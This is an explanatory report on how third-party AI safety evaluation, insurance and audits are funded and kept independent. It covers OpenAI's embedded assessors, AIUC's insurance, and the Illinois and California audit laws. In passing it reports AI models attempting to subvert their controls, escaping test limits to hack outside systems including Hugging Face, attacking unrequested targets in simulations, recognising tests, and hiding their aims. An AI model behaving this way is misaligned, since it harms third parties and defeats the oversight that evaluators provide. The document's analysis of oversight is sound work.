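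A larger budget alone wouldn't have solved this, because OpenAI decided how many people could come and for how long. In a separate review between 21 July and 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, examined OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI received a 61-page report, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The public got a broad summary ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the two nonprofits could not disclose on their own what it had removed.

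### Apollo's four months inside OpenAI

In September 2026 Altman promised that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo, METR, Goodfire and a nonprofit called Transluce. OpenAI also presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies had signed in September.

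Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes their subject as subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods that keep it, or its successors, under control. They will examine four claims:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
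- If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

The third claim is especially hard to confirm, because Apollo can't check everything that OpenAI's models have done. To use invented numbers, suppose Apollo examines 30,000 randomly chosen sessions and finds no attempt at subversion. By a standard rule of statistics, it can then be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3 / 30,000, or one in 10,000. If OpenAI's models run a million sessions a month, there could still be up to about 100 attempts a month. This also assumes that Apollo would recognise subversion, which is doubtful if a model is trying to hide it. A clean report would therefore be much stronger evidence against frequent, clumsy subversion than against rare, careful subversion.

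OpenAI supplies the models, the records and the computing for the tests. It is less clear who pays the six researchers' salaries. According to a summary by the marketing company Stan Ventures, OpenAI generally compensates outside assessors with money or subsidised computing, and neither depends on favourable results. As with SecureBio's grant, the hope of another payment could still influence an assessor. OpenAI and Apollo could remove the doubt about funding by publishing the financial terms.

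Control over publication is clearer. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms, under which Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms improve on the summer's review of the monitoring system.

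The rules on talking to employees are stricter. OpenAI chooses whom Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest people. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report. Apollo can publish what it learns from a conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers.

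These rules protect OpenAI from rumours, but they also discourage employees from reporting problems that managers would rather keep quiet. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety employees, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during outside work on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, the remaining employees will probably be careful about what they tell Apollo.

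Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but notes that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An assessor could therefore find that a model behaves well without learning whether OpenAI had skipped a promised safeguard.

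Apollo's product, Watcher, creates another conflict, because Apollo will study OpenAI's systems for monitoring AI agents while selling one of its own. In January it said that Watcher would focus on companies at the frontier of building or using such agents, and OpenAI is plainly one of them. Apollo might go easy on a possible customer, or be tempted to find OpenAI's monitoring inadequate because it has a replacement to offer. It could deal with both problems by promising not to sell Watcher to any developer it has assessed in the previous two years, though it would lose some of its most likely customers. Both sides recognise the problem, since OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has rules on conflicts and cool-off periods.

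The other three agreements suggest that a tester's legal form has little effect on how much OpenAI lets it see. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a narrower task than the survey it had proposed. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, describes only six weeks of work, on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Mowshowitz reports that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Goodfire also appears the least independent of the four, since Anthropic owns part of it and OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion.

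### When the tests themselves cause harm

A test of hacking ability can hurt people who never agreed to take part. Irregular, a venture-backed company, sells such tests to AI developers. Meta and Google have each linked a model's unauthorised entry into outside companies' systems to one of Irregular's tests. By their accounts, then, neither model was working for an ordinary customer at the time. But this explanation also suits Meta and Google, because it moves attention from their models to a contractor.

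OpenAI (2026) spreads the responsibility more widely. It wrote on 4 August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which models exceeded a test's intended limits. It blamed the way the tests were set up, combined with the growing abilities of recent models. Some of these tests deliberately reduce a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, so their results don't show how the public version normally behaves.

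The AI Security Institute also recorded 19 unauthorized actions on the internet in 122 runs of its own tests, or nearly one run in six if each happened in a different run. An unauthorized action online can be much less serious than breaking into a company, so this figure can't be compared directly with the incidents at Irregular. But it does show that a tester without customers or shareholders can lose control of a test.

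A commercial tester has an obvious motive to skip precautions. Building a sealed copy of a company's network takes time, and a client that wants to release its model next month may not want to wait. Much of the damage from an escaped model would also fall on third parties. But the same motive can't explain the Institute's incidents, and the Hugging Face attack came from a test that OpenAI ran itself. All of these cases involved powerful models, reduced or untested restraints, and some route to the outside world. Better isolation would have helped in all of them, regardless of who paid for the test.

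To find out whether funding matters, researchers would need to compare how often models went out of bounds in each tester's runs, using the same model, safeguards and kind of task. Two incidents would be a good record for Irregular in 5,000 runs but a terrible one in 50. The Institute's count is useful because it comes with the number of runs. Commercial testers could publish the same figures without naming clients or describing techniques, and developers could require this in their contracts.

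The Institute's work on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, shows a safer way to run such tests. The Institute tested an early version with OpenAI's filters for hacking requests switched off, but in a full simulation, so nobody outside it was at risk. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in 29.2 per cent of the runs, Astra attacked simulated targets it had not been asked to attack, by compromising software that they relied on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent.

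That result is useful to any company deciding whether to give Astra access to its computers, and it is relevant to existential risk because it concerns harmful actions that nobody requested. It came out on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model. Simulations are also imperfect evidence because a capable model may work out that its targets aren't real. Testers have to choose between a realistic test that might hurt strangers and a contained one that the model might recognise as a simulation.

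### How much money there is

Charities and governments spend far less on AI safety than developers spend on AI. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. That spending is now several times larger, although the total depends on what counts as safety work.

Three large commitments give a rough idea of the total. The AI Security Institute's budget is about $90 million a year. The OpenAI Foundation's planned resilience grants add a little over $130 million. Epoch AI, a research charity, lists about $26 million from Coefficient Giving in 2026. Together these come to nearly $250 million. The true total is certainly higher, because this leaves out METR's donors, other governments and most of Coefficient Giving's grants. But only some of the Foundation's grants concern extreme risks, and much of Epoch AI's work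 is measuring AI progress rather than safety research.

Even $250 million is less than a thousandth of the $310 billion a year that Jones's lower figure implies for the United States alone. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent as much on computing every two days as the Institute's annual budget.

Venture capital could help to close that gap quickly. Apollo can raise money for Watcher, sell the software and use the income to hire. It can also offer researchers shares, while METR would have to attract them with salary and the Institute with a sense of public duty. This advantage is strongest for software that many companies will buy. It is much weaker for an assessment of one developer, which only that developer, a government or a donor is likely to pay for. Such an assessment also loses much of its value if readers suspect that the fee affected its conclusions.

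The Institute has the most staff and the steadiest income, but politicians can change its purpose. In February 2025 the British government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security. Its American counterpart dropped "safety" from its name a few months later. A government that wants investment from AI companies may also hesitate to embarrass them. Still, governments have powers that charities and companies lack. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over what its attorney general called a "loss of control". He counted the Hugging Face attack among 80 such incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court can order a company to hand over documents that METR could only request.

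METR depends least on developers' money, but it needs enough donors to stay that way. A charity's funding can be concentrated in a few large grants. Epoch AI, for example, received a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026, more than twice Coefficient Giving's combined 2025 grants for Epoch's general and benchmark work. If one such donor lost interest, a charity might have to dismiss much of its staff. METR has a broader range of donors, but one of them, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, distributes money mostly from Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, so METR's donations aren't wholly separate from the industry.

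METR doesn't accept donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. This rule excludes the largest new source of charitable money in the field, the shares that Anthropic's founders and staff have pledged to give away. At the first day's share price, 1 per cent of Anthropic would pay for the AI Security Institute for nearly 200 years. METR could keep its rule and still benefit if some of those donors gave their shares irrevocably to an independent fund that sold them at once and chose its own grantees.

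## Insurance for AI failures and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company

An insurer has more reason than a tester to look for faults in an AI model, because it has to pay for the damage if a model it insures causes harm, while a tester that passed the same model keeps its fee. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up founded in 2024, is building a business on this incentive. Rune Kvist, who runs it, was Anthropic's first product hire, and his co-founder Rajiv Dattani was METR's chief operating officer.

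### From a safety standard to a policy

AIUC's customers sell or use AI agents, such as a customer-service agent that can promise a refund. The process, which Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025) outlines, has three steps:

1. AIUC writes a safety standard, AIUC-1, with more than 50 requirements, and revises it every quarter.
2. AIUC has the customer's agent tested against the standard. According to TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1*, there are about 5,000 trials, including attempts to talk the agent out of its rules or make it leak data. AI systems run them and people make the final check.
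3. Insurers offer to cover losses that the agent causes. The price, and whether they offer cover at all, depends on the results.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) compares AIUC-1 with three other standards. To limit made-up answers, AIUC-1 requires specific safeguards, such as a filter that checks whether an answer has a source, and the agent must reach a set score in tests. NIST, the American government's standards body, publishes a free, voluntary framework that recommends similar safeguards but sets no pass mark. Three of the paper's authors, including the lead author, work for AIUC. They disclose this and say that the other authors checked the comparison.

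AIUC arranges the cover, but established insurers back it, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). AIUC therefore loses less than the insurers do when a certified agent fails, which makes it more like an ordinary tester. TBPN Digest reports that AIUC is modeled partly on Moody's credit ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid Moody's and its competitors to rate mortgage investments, and many of the top-rated ones failed. AIUC's insurers can stop relying on its certificates if claims are high, but they may need years of claims to learn whether the certificates are reliable.

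### What AIUC has shown so far

AIUC raised $15 million in July 2025, and its investors included Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann (Fortune, 2025). Preqin's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company* values the company at about $57 million after that round and gives its legal name as Caliber Labs, PBC. AIUC raised another $40 million in September 2026, according to Neely's *AIUC $40m* (2026). Like Goodfire and Gray Swan, it therefore has venture investors who need a large exit.

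AIUC's first insured customer was ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. Businesses have set up more than three million voice agents with ElevenLabs' software, according to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026). The policy covers financial losses from made-up answers and data leaks. AIUC has said that its policies cover up to $50 million and that "the world's most trusted insurers" back them. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* repeats the claim about backing without naming the insurers.

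AIUC announced that the tests proved ElevenLabs' product is robust. An insurer's willingness to risk money is better evidence than a press release, but the strength of that evidence depends on the policy's terms. A $1 million policy full of exclusions would show very little confidence compared with a $50 million policy at a low premium.

The best evidence on whether certification reduces failures would come from comparing insurance claims for certified agents with those for similar uncertified ones. If one in 50 companies using uncertified agents had a serious failure each year, and certification halved that rate, a researcher would need to follow roughly 2,300 companies in each group for a year to detect the difference reliably. By then, most of the companies would be using newer models.

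### What other insurers have started to exclude

Until recently, most insurance policies did not mention AI. If a company's chatbot gave a customer harmful advice, the company's professional or general liability policy might cover the claim, even though the insurer had never priced that risk. Trout and colleagues report that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was still of this kind in March 2026. AIUC profits from such warnings. Some people in the industry called them overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026).

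Insurers with nothing to gain from AIUC's success are worried too. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American policies, filed clauses that have let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover since January 2026. WR Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions, and Trout and colleagues report that American regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of such forms. A broker quoted in Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) said that some policies now contain an "absolute AI exclusion".

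An approved exclusion may never appear in a policy. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that several insurers have said they have no current plans to use the exclusions they filed. Other insurers still cover AI but cap what they will pay on AI-related claims.

When insurers exclude AI failures from their policies, specialist insurers gain customers. Armilla, a competitor of AIUC, also tests models before insuring them, and it won't insure anything to do with medical diagnosis or mental health. Munich Re, one of the world's largest insurers, covers both companies that design AI models and companies that use them. Businesses could therefore have bought insurance that involves testing even if AIUC didn't exist, so AIUC's counterfactual impact is limited to whatever its standard adds.

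Insurance also encourages companies to use more AI. Dattani says large companies have held back because of legal liability, and AIUC wants to remove that obstacle. If certified agents failed half as often but businesses used three times as many of them, total failures would rise by 50 per cent.

Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses that come from the underlying model, which is the most important exclusion for existential risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80 per cent of the models that businesses build on, so a fault in one model could produce thousands of claims at once. Excluding these losses is prudent for an insurer, but it leaves the insurer with little financial interest in how frontier developers train their models, which is where the extreme risks are likely to start. AIUC-1 also has no requirements for the companies that train the models.

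### When cover makes people careful

Insurers have sometimes made a new technology safer because they wanted to pay fewer claims. In 1894, when electrical wiring was causing fires, American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to test equipment. Its certification mark became an informal requirement for getting insurance and for selling to many shops, and building codes later required certified products.

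In 1996 the laboratory introduced a standard for a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking. The American electrical code required the device three years later, and government engineers estimated that it could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, although other things also changed over those years. Insurers created the laboratory to protect their own profits and no longer fund it, but it has protected the public for more than a century.

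Insurance can also make people careless. In the 1980s, many American savings and loan associations were close to bankruptcy but could still attract deposits, because a federal fund insured the deposits. Some associations put the money into speculative property loans. The owners kept any profit from these loans, while the fund repaid depositors if the loans failed. The fund became insolvent, and taxpayers paid most of the cost.

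Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines when insurance reduces harm overall. It does so only if the insurer's testing, monitoring and pricing prevent more harm than the added carelessness of insured companies causes. He expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders, and much less with everyday product failures, because customers already punish companies whose products fail. Trout works for AIUC, yet his argument implies that the kind of insurance AIUC now sells has modest benefits.

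Insurers can also reduce claims in ways that don't reduce harm. Trout cites critics who found insurers encouraging box-ticking, or helping customers hide information that might be used against them in court. If an AI company hides its record of an accident, its insurer may save money, but other developers may repeat the mistake because they never learned of it.

### The part of a catastrophe that nobody pays for

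Suppose an AI system has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected cost is $10 million a year. An insurer that can pay at most $1 billion has an expected claim of $100,000 a year, so its premium reflects about 1 per cent of the expected harm. With a limit of $50 million, the expected claim is $5,000. Actual premiums would be higher, because insurers have expenses and must keep money in reserve, but those costs don't depend on damage above the limit.

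If a safeguard cost $1 million a year and halved the risk, it would save society $5 million a year but the insurer only $50,000. The insurer would have no reason to require it. The developer would have no reason to adopt it either if it had only $1 billion to lose, because limited liability protects its owners from the other $99 billion.

Insurers can pass part of a large risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, which pay high interest but lose their value if a specified disaster happens. These bonds provide only about 0.5 per cent of the cover for cyberattacks. Investors would need to understand a developer's models before they could price a bond for AI.

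An insurer can expect to pay nothing for human extinction, however much money it has, because there would be no humans left to sue, as the Bloomberg columnist Levine (2025) put it in *AI Insurance Is Expensive*. Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure extinction, but they think covering risks correlated with it may help to control them. An insurer facing a $1 billion claim for an AI that escapes and damages hospitals might insist on better containment, which could also stop a worse escape. But it would still pay for only as much containment as the $1 billion claim justified.

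### Making near misses expensive

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor and one of the co-authors of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, wants courts to charge developers for catastrophes before they happen. When an AI causes limited harm in a way that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages, a payment beyond the victim's actual loss, for the disaster that the developer risked. For the developer to face the full expected cost, the extra payment would have to be

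award = p × U / q

Here p is the yearly chance of the catastrophe, U is the part of the harm that nobody could pay for afterwards, and q is the yearly chance of a near miss that ends in a successful lawsuit. In the example, p is one in 10,000 and U is $99 billion. If q is one in 100, each award should be $990 million. An insurer with a $1 billion limit could pay that, and would then gain almost as much from a safeguard as society does.

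The calculation depends on a probability that a jury would have to guess. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, experts' estimates of how likely a far worse outcome had been could have differed by a factor of a thousand. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the victim's loss. If a near miss caused $1 million of ordinary damage, a $990 million award would be 990 times the loss, so legislators or judges would have to change the rules to allow it.

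Insurers may dislike the proposal because it makes claims harder to predict. Trout and colleagues note that other scholars would limit punitive damages for that reason. Developers would also have a strong motive to conceal near misses, and an AI that hid its aims until it could achieve them might cause no near misses beforehand.

The method can cover part of the risk of extinction, because the developer pays while people are still alive to collect. At the $10 million value of a life used earlier, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction has an expected cost to Americans of $3.4 billion a year. But if a near miss happened only once a century, the award would have to be $340 billion to cover that cost, more than most developers could pay.

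### Compulsory cover and the nuclear model

A government could require developers to buy insurance, to stop companies with little money from taking large risks with other people's lives. Trout warns against a broad requirement with low coverage limits, which would mostly cover routine failures. He would require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes only, preferably through a single specialised insurer. A developer could not use an insurer that it alone owned, because it would then be checking itself.

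Trout considers three objections: that nobody can price frontier AI risk, that insurers would become a powerful lobby, and that compulsory insurance would crowd out regulation. The last is especially serious for extinction risk, because a government that relied on insurance instead of safety rules would have nothing in place for a disaster that left nobody to file a claim. AIUC has a stake in the proposal because it would be an obvious candidate to test or insure frontier AI developers.

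Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. American nuclear operators have one, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Because members pay for each other's accidents, each has a reason to expose any who are careless. Frontier developers could also form a mutual, but they would have to let rivals inspect their safety practices, and as a group they might prefer low contributions to strict rules.

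The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 divides the cost of a nuclear accident into three layers. Private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, and the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion. Beyond that, operators owe nothing and the government is expected to step in. If the same terms applied to AI, private parties would pay 13.5 per cent of the cost of a $100 billion disaster, and their expected cost in the example would rise from $100,000 to $1.35 million a year.

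AI developers could afford a larger second layer, since Anthropic's share sale alone raised about $93.5 billion. But they would have to set the money aside in advance, because a disaster serious enough to require it would probably also cause AI companies' shares to collapse.

Trout and colleagues credit the Act with drawing private insurers and electricity companies into nuclear power, and say it has brought the government a modest net income. By contrast, they call the American government's support for terrorism insurance after the attacks of 11 September 2001 a straight subsidy, and cite evidence that it encouraged carelessness. The difference suggests that a state should charge for its guarantee.

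A cap on liability still lets developers ignore any damage above it. Nuclear plants also need a federal licence and undergo government inspections, so the Act alone doesn't explain their safety record. Trout and colleagues suggest that a government could demand security measures and openness from AI developers in return for covering the top layer. Those conditions are the only part of the scheme that would directly address extinction risk, and a government could impose them without selling insurance.

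## Audit laws in Illinois and California

A government can create customers for safety work by requiring companies to buy it. Companies listed on American stock exchanges have to pay an accounting firm to audit their accounts, and accounting firms would sell far fewer audits if the law didn't require them. Illinois has passed a similar law for AI that will require the largest developers, from 2028, to pay an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety rules. California will approve AI auditors but won't require developers to hire one.

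An auditor checks whether a developer kept its promises, such as promises to run particular tests and act on the results. This differs from most of METR's and Apollo's work, which is testing what models can do or tend to do.

### What the three laws require

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits*. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes on the bill of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate.

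Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It covers the risk of a model contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model has to contribute by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human supervision, or by escaping control. Most such incidents would fall far short of extinction, but researchers think AI could cause an existential catastrophe mainly in these same ways.

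Each of these developers must publish a "frontier AI framework", which sets out how it will find and reduce such risks, and must then follow it. The auditor reads the unredacted records, though the developer can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and without taking notes. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any departures and assesses the developer's internal controls.

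California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on 9 September. SB 813 requires a state agency to decide by 2028 how it will approve "independent verification organizations", which can be companies, universities or nonprofits (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). From 2029, AB 1405 requires auditors to register before selling audits of a company's AI controls for compliance with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

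| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Anyone who chooses to buy an assessment | Auditors who check AI controls for compliance with state law |
| Standard for the audit | The Act's requirements, including the developer's own framework | Methods the auditor proposes when it applies for approval | Recognised industry standards, where they exist |
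| Who may do the audit | Any competent third party with access to experts in frontier safety | Organisations the state has approved | Registered auditors |
| Who chooses and pays | The developer | The company under assessment | The law leaves this open and allows reasonable fees from the company |
| What becomes public | A summary and a redacted copy of the report, within 30 days | No duty to publish the assessment | Details about the auditor, but not its reports |
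| Legal consequence | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | A court may consider the audit as evidence | The state can strike off an auditor who breaks the rules |

Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. California and New York require developers to publish safety information but not to have anyone check it.

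The clear thresholds in Illinois matter because an audit law can fail if companies decide for themselves whether it applies. In 2023 New York City began requiring employers to publish yearly bias audits of their automated hiring tools. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Many of the others may have been exempt, since the law covers only tools that substantially replace human judgement. But outsiders could not tell which employers were exempt and which were breaking the law. A developer with a $500 million business and a very large training run will find it harder to argue that the Illinois law doesn't apply.

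The fines are tiny for companies of this size. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $3 million about every 24 minutes. A published finding that a developer had broken its own rules would probably cost the developer more than a fine, because banks and governments consider such findings when choosing suppliers.

A more serious weakness is that each developer writes the rules it will be judged by. The Act lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including risks from models a developer uses only internally, but it doesn't say how much risk is acceptable. Because developers can be fined for breaking their frameworks, they have a reason to promise less. If the Act had been in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, Anthropic would have had to publish the new policy and a justification within 30 days. The next auditor would then have checked its conduct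 against the weaker version.

The audits would still fill the gap that Mowshowitz found in OpenAI's embedded assessments, because an Illinois auditor has to check whether a developer follows its own safety rules. A developer that skipped a safeguard it had announced could no longer expect outsiders to miss it.

### A legal reward that California dropped

An early version of California's SB 813, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have given developers a reason to buy audits without requiring them to. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. For a company facing large lawsuits, that protection could have been worth far more than the price of an audit.

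But such a certificate is as valuable to a careless developer as to a careful one. A developer that mainly wanted protection from lawsuits would look for the easiest auditor. The final law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case, so a judge or jury can consider how good the audit was. This greatly reduces the incentive to buy a bad audit, but it also greatly reduces the incentive to buy any audit.

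Legislators also loosened AB 1405. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version only bars an individual from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for OpenAI could apply as soon as they finish auditing it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its terms. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all three.

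The accord is in some ways more demanding than the Illinois law, because the auditor has to assess whether a company's controls work as intended, including those meant to stop its models from hacking into other people's systems. An auditor in Illinois could find that a developer had fully followed its framework even if the framework was poor. The accord also took effect immediately, and OpenAI already counts its embedded evaluators towards meeting it.

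But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies how to test a model. The auditors report to the company's own board, and none of the four commitments requires the company to publish what they find. A company could hire a friendly consultant for a week and claim to have complied. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops.

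### Private regulators that compete for clients

The idea behind much of this is older than the laws. In 2019 Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed what they called regulatory markets for AI. Their scheme works in four steps:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods will achieve that outcome.
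3. Every company in the industry must buy regulation from one of them, but can choose which and can switch.
4. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of a regulator whose clients fall short.

Hadfield and Clark argue that governments can't keep up with AI because they lack the staff, the information and the speed. A private regulator can pay enough to hire technical staff and can raise money to develop better tests. It also has a reason to look for cheaper ways to reach the same level of safety, because companies will prefer a regulator that finds them. A government writing detailed rules has no such incentive, and its rules may be out of date by the time they take effect.

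The obvious danger is that private regulators will compete by being lenient. Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault and cares only about money. It will report the fault if

q × L > F

Here F is the future income the auditor would lose if the developer switched auditors, L is what the auditor would lose if others discovered that it had hidden the fault, and q is the chance of that discovery. If the developer pays $3 million a year and would otherwise stay for three more years, F is $9 million. If L is $45 million, the auditor is better off financially reporting the fault only when q is above 20 per cent.

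Hadfield and Clark address this danger in their fourth step, in which the government measures the outcome and punishes regulators that have let it get worse. That could work for self-driving cars, which make millions of trips and have accidents often enough to measure. It works much worse for existential risk, because a private regulator could be useless for ten years without a catastrophe happening. The government would have to judge it by signs of danger, such as near misses and hidden faults that other auditors found, and companies can conceal many of those.

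No American law yet follows the full scheme. The first version of SB 813 came fairly close, since the attorney general would have approved private bodies that presented a plan for acceptable risk. According to DLA Piper (2026), a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license and oversee private auditors that large developers would hire. Developers would still choose their own auditor, so much would depend on how closely the government supervised the auditors. Virginia has told officials to study a similar system.

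### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Economists have tested what happens when companies pay their own auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute have to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. Until recently, each factory chose its auditor, negotiated the fee and paid it directly. The regulator can fine or close a factory that breaks the limits, so factories have good reason to want low readings.

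Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to run a two-year randomised trial, which they published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They took 473 factories and put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules. The other 240 kept the old system. The new rules made four changes:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory, so the factory could neither pick a lenient one nor dismiss a strict one.
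- **Central payment.** Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool, set high enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
- **Re-checks.** Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of factories, soon after the auditor's visit, and took the same measurements again.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the re-checks.

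The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (harmful dust and soot), when the true figure was 59 per cent. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit, and some auditors probably never took a measurement.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the factories under the new rules, where someone other than the factory paid them. This is strong evidence that the incentives caused most of the problem.

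Emissions fell too, by a modest 0.21 standard deviations. If readings followed a bell curve, that would move a typical factory from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. The factories that had polluted most made the largest cuts, and they were also the most likely to face heavy penalties. Honest reports reduced pollution because the regulator could act on them and factories expected it to. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment for its audit system.

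The trial has two limits as a guide to designing AI audits. The researchers introduced three of the changes together, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Also, a second visit can confirm whether a pollution reading was correct, but two honest auditors could disagree about whether a developer "substantially complied" with its framework, because that is a matter of judgement.

### Who pays for a credit rating

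Credit ratings are closer to AI audits in this respect, because they also depend on judgement. Moody's and Standard & Poor's rate how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Both used to charge investors for their ratings, but Moody's switched to charging borrowers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, found that Moody's gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's to the same bonds while only Moody's was charging borrowers. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

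Competition made credit ratings less reliable. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, 2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained customers in an industry, the two older agencies gave higher ratings there, and their ratings became worse at predicting which borrowers would default. The most expensive failure was in mortgage securities. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of those it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the American government's inquiry into the 2008 crisis.

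This evidence is weaker than a randomised trial, because other things changed in the 1970s and the crisis had many causes besides ratings. But it is consistent with the evidence from Gujarat, and it suggests that reputation alone won't keep auditors honest. The rating agencies became more lenient even though they published their opinions and had valuable reputations to protect.

In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign rating agencies to new mortgage securities and similar products. The final law required a study first, and regulators never set up the system.

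### Which safeguards the AI laws contain

Illinois and California have adopted the easiest protections. Illinois prohibits an auditor and its client from having a financial interest in each other, and prohibits fees that depend on the audit's result. California's SB 813 has the same rule on fees. California's AB 1405 prohibits auditors from assessing systems they helped build and from assigning anyone who worked for the client on the same subject in the previous year.

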